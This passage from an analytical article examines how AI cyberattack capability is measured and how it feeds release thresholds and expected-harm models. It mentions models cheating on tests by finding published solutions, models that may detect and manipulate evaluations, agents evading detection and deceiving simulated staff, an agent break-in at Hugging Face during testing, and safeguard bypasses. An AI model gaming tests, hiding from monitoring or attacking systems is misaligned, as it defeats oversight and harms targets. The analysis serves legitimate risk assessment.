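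Part of the gain may have come from giving the model a second attempt. According to a summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the researchers reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, and a rerun could have succeeded with the original budget. In the example curve above, an independent second attempt at every failed task would multiply the 50 percent horizon by 2.4, enough to raise it from 3.1 hours to 7.4 without any extra tokens per attempt. The real effect must have been smaller, because a model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. Rerunning the failures at 2 million tokens as well would separate the effect of the second attempt from that of the larger budget.

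AISI keeps its budget at 2.5 million tokens because, without a limit, the latest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The calculation requires the success rate to fall below 80 percent within the range of task lengths tested, and AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. If a model completes every task, the data fit a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 hours equally well.

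Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the limit. Such a test is saturated, meaning that it is too easy to show differences between the best models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who had concluded by late 2025 that public hacking tests were "totally saturated".

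Harder tasks solve this problem only for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it failed every run on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra then completed every Zero Energy run that wasn't cut short. Judged by success alone, the test went from too hard to too easy between two OpenAI models. Time and cost still distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra, which needed more than twice as much of each. Slater also wants future tests to measure how much effort or money an attack takes.

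### Whether a time horizon measures replaced labour

A time horizon gives some indication of how much human work AI can replace, because AISI and METR have timed real experts, a baseline that most incident reports lack. If a model completes The Last Ones alone, it has done work that would take an expert about 20 hours in that setting.

However, the horizon measures difficulty, not the amount of work. The model with a four-hour horizon could be used in two campaigns that would each take an expert 100 hours, one made up of a hundred one-hour tasks and the other of five 20-hour tasks. It would be expected to complete about 80 hours' worth of the first campaign and 16 hours' worth of the second. If a person did the rest, the human share of replaced labour would be about 20 percent in the first campaign and 84 percent in the second.

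Breaking the long tasks into short ones could improve the second result. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign built a scaffold that divided tasks this way. But dividing the work well takes time and skill, and a model's score on ready-made tasks doesn't account for that effort.

The 20 percent figure also leaves out the time an operator spends checking the model's work. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model shows that it has succeeded by finding hidden text. There is no equivalent proof on a real network, so an operator has to find out which fifth of the one-hour tasks failed. If checking took six minutes per task, it would add 10 hours and raise the human share to 30 percent.

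The baseline is least reliable for the long tasks that matter most. AISI has only a few human times for its six longest tasks, and the 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. In METR's original study, skilled professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer sets of tasks, so hiring an expert for the stated number of hours would not guarantee the result. A model that always succeeds at such a task may therefore replace more labour than the task's listed time suggests.

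The tests also leave out some of the work at the start and end of a campaign. Researchers choose the target, set the goal and usually provide access to the network. They don't ask the model to sell what it steals or negotiate a ransom. An attacker would still have to do these things or automate them another way.

Human work also goes into the scaffold. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* analysed a contest in which one participant spent 17 hours designing an agent and another team used a system that took about 500 hours to develop. At 20 expert hours per attack, the second system would have to complete 25 attacks the size of The Last Ones to replace as much labour as it took to build. AISI avoids most of this work by using a simple scaffold to measure time horizons, though it accepts that a stronger one would give better results.

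Models also sometimes benefit from human work by cheating. Peters caught several searching the web for published solutions and had to restrict their network access. Counting such a run as a success would credit the model with work done by whoever wrote the solution. AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy test.

### Varying the help and the defences

Researchers could measure the human share directly by varying how much help the model receives. *BountyBench* (2025) does something close to this with security flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It gives the agent one of four levels of information: nothing about the flaw, its general category, its category and the title of the original report, or the full report.

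| Information given | Total time, first set of runs | Total time, second set of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,163 minutes | 1,850 minutes |
| Category | 1,104 minutes | 1,450 minutes |
| Category and title | 1,243 minutes | 1,335 minutes |
| Full report | 679 minutes | 480 minutes |

The full report reduced the total time by 42 percent in one set and 74 percent in the other. The smaller hints helped much less, and in the first set the title seemed to increase the time slightly, probably by chance. These are running times, not success rates, so some of the shorter times could come from agents that gave up quickly. Still, the comparison suggests that a little guidance doesn't always help much. Whoever wrote the full report had already found the flaw, so the time it saved also suggests that much of the work lies in finding a flaw rather than exploiting it.

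The same approach would work on a cyber range. Researchers could let a person help the model for a total of 0, 10, 30 or 120 minutes and record how often the attack succeeded. If 30 minutes were enough for an 80 percent success rate on The Last Ones, the human share of replaced labour would be half an hour out of 20 hours, or 2.5 percent, for that model and that success rate. Repeating the experiment with novice and expert helpers would show how much skill the helper needs. Researchers could also remove approval points one at a time to see whether human approval improves the attack or only slows it down.

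The defences in a test matter at least as much as the help the model gets. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can succeed without stealth. Zero Energy has automated security controls but no team watching the network. An agent that finishes Zero Energy in 15 hours might be disconnected after 20 minutes on a network with human defenders, or it might go unnoticed.

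Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses long scenarios with simulated employees, whom the model may try to deceive, and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a large improvement despite some resistance. Simulated employees and automatic responses may still be easier to get past than a good security team.

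Irregular's shorter challenges show that abilities can improve unevenly. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on simulated network attacks was 100 percent, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success rate on evasion (avoiding detection) was 52 percent, up from 51. If an attack required one success of each kind and the two were independent, its overall chance of success would rise only from 48 to 52 percent. Tests without defenders would not reveal this bottleneck and could overstate the newer model's improvement against a well-monitored network.

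An operator might also have to step in more often when defenders respond, for example to decide whether to abandon an intrusion or try again from another machine. Researchers could test this on a range with a live security team, recording the operator's interventions along with the model's success rate. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges, which would make this experiment possible.

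## Models that turn the measures into expected harm

A model that can take over a test network on its own has not yet harmed anyone. The damage it leads to also depends on how many people use it to attack, how often they try and what happens to the victims when they succeed. Risk models combine these quantities, usually for one type of attack over one year:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

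An attempt here means an attack on one target, so a campaign can include many attempts.

Required operator skill mainly affects the number of attackers, because more people can try an attack that takes less expertise. The human share of effort affects the number of attempts per attacker, because someone with fixed working hours can attack more often if each attempt takes less of their time. Campaign compression can also allow more attempts, and it can raise the chance of success by giving defenders less time to respond. None of the three measures determines the harm from a successful attack, which depends largely on who the victim is and what the attacker does to them.

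### A worked example

Suppose 20 criminals each work 2,000 hours a year. AI agents cut the human labour per attempt from 100 hours to 10, but they are less reliable than the criminals were.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 2% |
| Successes per attacker per year | 2 | 4 |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
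| Expected harm per year | $4 million | $8 million |

Attempts rise tenfold, but successes only double. If the chance of success had fallen to 1 percent, AI would have made no difference to the harm. The human share of replaced labour is 10 percent per attempt but 50 percent per successful attack, because each success, including the work spent on failed attempts, now takes 500 hours of human work instead of 1,000.

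The other two factors may change as well. Criminals who attack ten times as often may run out of lucrative victims. If the average harm per success fell to $50,000, the total would return to $4 million. If the harm per success instead stayed the same but 20 beginners joined in, with a 1 percent chance of success, the total would be $12 million, so doubling the number of attackers would increase the harm by only half.

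Whether criminals attack depends on their costs. According to *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack that costs c and brings in b when it works becomes unprofitable once defenders block more than 1 − c/b of attempts. At $50 an hour, the labour in the example costs $5,000 per attempt without AI and $500 with it. Without AI, defenders block 90 percent of attempts, so the criminals only break even if a successful attack brings in $50,000. With AI, defenders block 98 percent but would have to block more than 99 percent to make the attacks unprofitable. If running the agents cost another $500 per attempt, the criminals would again only break even.

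*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that failures do little to constrain profit-seeking attackers who are mainly short of human labour. Failures still limit the damage, since the harm in the example would have risen tenfold if the success rate had stayed at 10 percent.

Compression matters most when an attack takes about as long as defenders need to stop it. Suppose defenders take 24 hours on average to find and remove an intruder, and are equally likely to do so at any moment. An intruder who needs 48 hours will finish before being removed about 14 percent of the time, and one who needs 6 hours about 78 percent. This eightfold compression makes success nearly six times as likely. The same compression would help an intruder who needed only 2.4 hours much less, raising their chance of success from 90 to 99 percent.

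Defenders can also speed up. In the example, responding in 3 hours on average would bring the six-hour intruder's chance of success back down to 14 percent. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a theoretical model of how defenders should spend their money, supports this approach. When attacks were cheapest, the best strategy put all additional spending into faster response. Compared with a defender whose response speed was fixed, a defender using this strategy could expect systems to spend 62 percent less time compromised and had 38 percent lower total costs.

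Human labour per attempt limits the number of attempts if attackers are short of working hours, while the duration of each attack limits it if they can run only one at a time. Multiplying attempts by both the labour saving and the compression would therefore be a mistake.

### Nine models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the four-factor formula to nine types of attack. They range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's cyber unit stealing weapons designs. The others include ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of electricity networks.

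For each type, the researchers first estimated the four factors assuming AI gives attackers negligible help, using historical cases, threat reports and advice from security experts. They then split the attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, such as initial access and lateral movement. They assigned each tactic a chance of success, assuming the previous one had worked, and multiplied these chances to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The same percentage-point gain therefore has a larger effect on a step that is less likely to succeed. Raising one step from 20 to 40 percent doubles the attack's overall chance, while raising another from 80 to 100 percent increases it by only a quarter.

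To estimate what AI would change, Murray and colleagues used tasks from BountyBench and from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine a model that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. The experts then estimated values such as how many groups would attempt the attack with that model or how often they would get in. For each, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them.

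This takes a lot of expert time. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a group discussion in between. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight types of attack, the researchers simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

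The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplied the values to get a possible level of harm. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of possible harms.

In seven of the nine types, expected harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, and amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead these attackers or slow them down. The experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which in itself lowered the average. These two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes skilled attackers less dangerous.

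Attempts per attacker, the factor most closely tied to the human share of effort, was never the largest driver of change. Murray and colleagues measured each factor's contribution by the logarithm of its change. By that method, attempts would be the largest driver in the worked example, at 59 percent of the total change, and the drop in success would account for the other 41 percent, in the opposite direction. The simulated experts evidently did not expect labour savings to increase attacks as much as in the worked example. They mentioned the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure, which AI does not remove by doing more of the hands-on work.

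But the simulated experts may also have estimated quantities too low. Murray and colleagues could compare them with human experts on the small-company ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times as high. Moderate disagreements can produce such a gap because the factors are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the dollars per success were each 55 percent lower, the total would be about one-eleventh as large.

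### The link from benchmark scores to real attacks

The weakest part of these models is the step from a benchmark score to a change in what attackers do. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connects the two, so they had to rely on experts' judgement. Some answers suggest that the experts found the question difficult. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty, and another, who apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline, gave a figure only a third of it.

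The simulation shows how the experts' uncertainties combine, but if all nine overestimate the importance of a benchmark score, more runs won't correct the mistake. The benchmarks are an especially poor match for phishing, the attack type with the largest estimated uplift, because neither tests whether a model can deceive people.

Benchmarks also become too easy. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) built a follow-up model in July 2026. They rejected Cybench because AI could already solve about 93 percent of it, and relied mainly on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Its 32-step intrusion is a better stand-in for a real attack than a short puzzle, but it doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack. Anterola and colleagues chose most of their other inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative.

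They also point out that if agents can run attacks without people, the number of attacks may grow with what the AI can do rather than with the number of attackers. Multiplying attackers by attempts per attacker would still give the total, but counting attackers would no longer help much in predicting it, because one person with enough money for computing might account for most of the attacks.

Another gap is defence. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' reactions because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster, and Anterola and colleagues set the benefit of defensive AI to zero. Subtracting a fixed percentage for better defence would only partly fix this, because each side reacts to the other. In the game-theoretic model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), both sides invest in AI, and more defensive AI can increase the attacker's return on their own AI because there is more defence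 to wear down. Defenders could still gain overall, but perhaps by less than their investment would suggest.

### Which stage AI makes cheaper

Rodriguez and colleagues designed Google DeepMind's framework for testing models around the costly stages of an attack, where help from AI would matter most.

To decide which attacks to study, they examined more than 12,000 instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents. They settled on seven patterns:

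- phishing
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which sends unauthorised commands to a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which makes a website run malicious code in visitors' browsers

Rodriguez and colleagues compare this list to the basket of goods that economists use to track inflation. Measuring how AI changes the cost of each pattern over time would show whether attacks in general are getting cheaper. The 12,000 instances are useful for choosing the basket because they show what people wanted from AI, but they don't measure how much it saved them.

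To find the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. The experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses for each stage of the seven-stage attack chain, assuming a Google security expert of median skill did the work. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of an attack's resources.

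| Stage | Average share of resources | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

If AI eliminated the resources needed for the last four stages in the table, it would automate more than half of the stages but save only 28 percent of the total resources. An attacker could then carry out about 1.4 attacks with the resources previously needed for one. Doing the same for weaponization alone would save 36 percent and allow nearly 1.6 attacks. Reconnaissance would then account for 30 percent of the remaining resources, so bottlenecks have to be identified again whenever AI improves.

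Which stage AI performs matters even more for the skill an attack requires. An attack might take 100 hours, of which 5 go to a step that only 100 people in the world can do, while 10,000 people could do the rest. If AI did 90 of the easier hours, the human share would fall to 10 percent, but there would still be only 100 possible attackers. If AI did only the 5 difficult hours, the human share would be 95 percent, and the number of possible attackers would rise to 10,000. Reporting only the total human share would make the first case look far more alarming.

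The percentages in the survey are rough. All 13 attacks were unusually damaging, and for six of them only one expert made a full estimate. A single case can also change the averages a lot. Removing the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 lowers the share for actions on objectives from 17.6 to 11 percent. An ordinary ransomware group that rents its malware would probably have very different costs from the state agency behind Stuxnet, another of the 13 cases. Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges, but that result is now only of historical interest.

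The survey suggests where the nine risk models could miss some of AI's effect. Murray and colleagues sometimes gave reconnaissance and resource development (which covers much of the same work as weaponization) a 100 percent chance of success, since an attack can't begin without them. AI can't raise that chance, so its help with these stages can affect the result only if the experts accounted for it elsewhere, as more attempts or a higher chance of success in later steps. Estimating each stage's cost as well as its chance of success would show that help.

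### Whether attackers use AI, and what harm follows

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a model's capability is not a measure of risk by itself, because risk also depends on whether attackers adopt the capability and how much harm it does when they use it. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them reach many more victims, is easy to use or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers.

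Their main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable increase in 2023, although ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and researchers had shown that language models write good phishing emails. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a company that gave away domain names. The difficulty of writing the emails may never have been what limited phishing. Some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Testing how convincing a model's emails are would then be the wrong way to estimate its effect on phishing.

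Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading 2024 models on 100 requests for the kind of technical help an attacker might want. The models complied at least 90 percent of the time, and between a third and just over half of their answers were correct. The researchers rated the risk as moderate. A chatbot could help attackers learn and work a little faster, but it did not let them operate on a much larger scale or enable complete novices to carry out an attack.

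That rating applied to chatbots and is now out of date for AI in general. The researchers had warned that automating the work that follows a break-in would be more worrying, and attackers were using agents to do this within the year. This also supports a counterargument the researchers discuss themselves, that wide testing can provide an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. Their point about measurement still holds, because a test can show that something has become possible without showing how often it will happen.

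The expected-harm models only partly address this objection. They can represent adoption through the numbers of attackers and attempts, and impact through the harm per success. But Murray and colleagues calculate the added risk as if every attacker in a scenario made full use of AI. Suppose 20 percent of attackers adopt AI and become five times as harmful. If they were previously as harmful as other attackers, total harm would rise by a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8. Applying the fivefold increase to everyone would greatly overstate the change.

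The phishing result has a similar weakness. The simulated experts based their high estimate partly on AI's ability to write personalised emails, an inference that Lukošiūtė and Swanda warn against. That inference may be more reasonable here, because the scenario involves researching a particular company and altering a real invoice, where a believable message matters more than in mass phishing. But records of actual invoice fraud would be better evidence than either argument.

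Measuring impact requires a baseline for harm. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates and puts the annual cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total consists of roughly $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, so it misses much of the harm from espionage.

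Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage, an increase of nearly 14 percent on the $500 billion baseline. But Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete for anyone to directly detect a 20 percent increase, which would be $100 billion a year. The expected-harm models are therefore difficult to check even afterwards. If the $68 billion estimate were too high or too low by a factor of two, the damage totals might not show it.

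About 73 percent of the $68 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. Anterola and colleagues caution that this share results from how they divided up the baseline and is not an independent finding. The large share also makes the total sensitive to defence, since they expect defensive AI to work best against these common attacks. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from them, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

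Expected harm is even harder to estimate for rare disasters, because past attacks don't show how often they will happen. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* collection, examines whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. If it cost $1 trillion, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would add $1 billion to expected annual harm, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 would add $100 million. A century without such an attack would be unsurprising at either probability.

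## Using the measures to decide whether to release a model

AI developers can't wait for reliable estimates of expected harm before each release, so they rely on capability thresholds to trigger safeguards. Companies first set these thresholds voluntarily, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these policies have since served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

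### How the cyber thresholds are worded

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that November, still used the Critical category.

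According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. "Hardened" means well protected.

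Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google also sets alert thresholds to flag models that might reach the full threshold before the next complete assessment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has no cyber threshold, although the company has published much of the evidence on AI-assisted attacks. The policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic says it focuses the policy on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and deals with legal thresholds, such as those in SB 53, in separate documents.

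Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should assess whether a model would enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by lowering the barriers to entry or increasing an attack's impact. They define their own risk tiers.

| Policy | What the cyber threshold depends on | Evidence that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Autonomy, difficulty of the targets and, for zero-days, number of systems | Test results and expert assessments |
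| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Uplift and harm | Early-warning tests, expert assessments and other information |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in this policy | |
| EU Code of Practice | Skill, scale and harm | The developer's own risk assessment |

None of these thresholds depends on speed, so a high campaign compression would not trigger any of them directly. The human share of effort matters only for OpenAI's threshold, and only when it is zero. Taken literally, "without human intervention" would exclude a model that needed one minute of help per exploit, although that minute would make little difference to an attacker.

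The policies also contain no numbers, so a developer that measures an uplift of 18 percentage points still has to judge whether that is "sufficient" and how many systems count as "many". Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

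### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of the company's models to be classified at that level.

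According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led testing, and built working exploits for them. This is strong evidence of capability, because the software was real and the flaws were new. But to conclude from two examples that the model could do this to "many" systems, OpenAI needed either more examples or a judgement that these two were typical.

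It is also unclear from the phrase "expert-led" what the experts did. If they only supplied the software and checked the results, the test measured autonomy. But if they pointed the model towards promising parts of the code, they may have done some of the hardest work themselves. A count of their interventions would show which is closer. OpenAI's September announcement described Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than "without human intervention". The first may only be a plainer wording of the second, but a model that needs occasional help would meet only the first.

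OpenAI released Astra anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a rollout first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT subscribers. So the threshold determined which safeguards the model needed, and the decision to release it depended on whether OpenAI thought those safeguards were good enough.

Testers should switch off a model's safeguards to find out whether it has reached a threshold, as AISI did on the Zero Energy range. They should leave the safeguards on to find out how much the released model would help attackers.

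An uplift that is small because of safeguards can also rise quickly. Suppose a model without safeguards would raise novices' success rate from 20 to 60 percent, and its safeguards stop nine in ten novices from getting any useful help. The average uplift then falls from 40 percentage points to 4. If one of the novices who still gets help publishes a way around the safeguards, the average uplift could return to 40 points within days. Google therefore considers both how well the safeguards work in tests and how likely attackers are to get past them.

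### Four questions about each measure

A useful trigger should be measurable before release, have a baseline, be hard to distort through test design, and track harm. The table applies these requirements to the three measures and to success in solo tests, where the model works alone.

| Measure | Measurable before release? | Baseline? | Can the test setup distort it? | Does it track harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
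| Human share of effort | Yes, on a cyber range | Only for replaced labour | Yes, through the scaffold and the counting rule | Weakly |
| Campaign compression | For some stages | Yes, if testers time experts | Yes, through the model's running speed and the choice of stages | Mainly when defenders are racing to respond |
| Required operator skill | Yes, but trials take months | Yes, a control group | Yes, through refusals and the choice of participants | More directly, through the number of attackers |
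| Success in solo tests | Yes, often within days | None needed for an absolute threshold | Yes, through the scaffold and token budget | Indirectly |

Figures from real incidents fail the first requirement because they exist only after attackers have used the model. They can still justify withdrawing a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, argues that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that customers reach through a company's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse and the company could then cut off access. That argument does not apply to models with downloadable weights, which a developer cannot recall. Even when a company can cut off access, the first victims are harmed before the misuse is discovered.

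Trials are too slow for many decisions. RAND's trial took about eight months from start to publication, whereas OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical less than four weeks after suspecting it. A trial of an earlier model could have informed that decision, but a trial of Astra itself could not have been ready in time.

#### Choosing a baseline

Google measures a model's effect against a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached the cyber threshold. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. If one of them is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model probably adds little risk.

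Both comparisons are reasonable, but the comparison with other public models can hide a gradual increase in harm. If each of ten releases raised expected harm by 5 percent over the models already available, every developer could fairly call its contribution small, yet total expected harm would rise by 63 percent. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to approve the risk report if comparisons with other companies' models play a major role in a decision to go ahead. It also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited.

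Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons shows how a policy could define required skill. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would otherwise require "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Anthropic suggests that "small number" could mean hundreds, and that "otherwise" could mean in a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023.

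A cyber version could test whether a team without specialists in exploiting software could attack a well-protected network. Fixing the baseline at 2023 would stop it from drifting upwards as models improve, but the baseline would become harder to test over time, because participants would have learned from newer models and the old ones might no longer be available.

#### Tests that underestimate a model

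Testers can underestimate a model. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which lets the model try several times and keeps the best result. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds on 30 percent of single attempts would succeed at least once in five attempts 83 percent of the time. Anthropic believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

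Developers have a reason to prefer low scores, which can spare them expensive safeguards, but high scores are also good advertising. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra in its launch announcement by citing a 100 percent score on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A perfect score mostly shows that the test is saturated, so it is of little help in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its standards for misaligned AI, partly because future models may be better able to detect and manipulate testing.

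Progress between models can also be abrupt. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. If the trigger had been 50 percent, GPT-5 would have seemed well below it three months before another model far exceeded it. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose, and the company may adjust them if progress speeds up.

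#### Measurability and harm

A threshold that tracks harm closely tends to be hard to test. Google's wording refers to expected harm, the thing people ultimately care about, but nobody can observe a model's expected harm before its release. Testers can observe much more directly whether a model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical. However, a model could meet that definition and do little damage because few attackers can get access to it, or fall short and do a lot by helping thousands of ordinary criminals.

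### Thresholds on uplift or on autonomy

The argument for uplift thresholds is that attackers already have search engines, conventional tools and other models, so a new model is dangerous to the extent that it lets them do more than they could with those. A threshold that doesn't account for this could restrict a model that gives attackers almost nothing new, and defenders would lose a useful tool.

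*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, provides some evidence for this view. Experts rated between 19 and 69 percent of AI-assisted attack plans as expert-level, depending on the subject, and all four subjects exceeded the study's 10 percent threshold for expert-level instruction. But the model produced a material improvement over internet access only in the radiological subject. A threshold based on the quality of the model's output would have flagged all four subjects, including three where the study did not confirm any material uplift.

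Uplift thresholds can also identify models that are dangerous only when humans use them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High cyber threshold requires automation, even though AI might "massively boost humans" before it can automate attacks.

Aguirre and colleagues, who ran the RAND trial, recommend that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. They also want trials with human participants, focused on bottleneck tasks, to become a standard part of testing. Such a rule would fill a gap, but if regulators accepted trials of any size, developers could comply by running small ones that were unlikely to detect uplift.

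One argument for basing thresholds on autonomy or absolute capability is that the tests are fast and repeatable. A government institute can run the same solo test on every company's models in a few days, without recruiting participants. The results also don't depend on what a control group knew or which other models were available at the time.

High autonomy can also be good evidence of potential uplift, because a model that needs only a goal may require very little hacking skill from its user. The computing cost would not stop many people either. Thesis9 puts it at about $50 for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy. Waiting for a trial to confirm that novices benefit from such a model would take time the developer could use to strengthen its safeguards.

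Autonomy thresholds also cover attacks that have no human attacker. Uplift is undefined for the Hugging Face break-in, which agents carried out during testing, before any release, but their ability to do it was plainly dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this incident and early evidence about Astra led the company to pause one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The company also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. A policy that considered only what a model adds for its users would have given OpenAI no reason to do this.

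The two kinds of threshold miss different dangers, so a developer would do better to let either one trigger safeguards. It could start with solo tests because they are quick. If the model completes realistic attacks alone, that is enough reason to apply safeguards. If it fails, the developer should study where it gets stuck and whether people at different skill levels can get it past that point. Trials with people would then be needed mainly for models that can't yet finish an attack alone, because that is where they add the most information.

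### Testing an uncertain estimate against a threshold

Any measured uplift has a margin of error, so a policy needs a rule for deciding when an estimate has crossed the threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, provides one. In its study, one group planned an attack with only the internet, a second used a model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

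The researchers counted uplift as material if at least one type of score met two conditions, both for plans written with AI from the start and for plans revised with it:

- The improvement was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, after a correction for making many comparisons.
- The improvement was at least 10 percent of the score's range, which is 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

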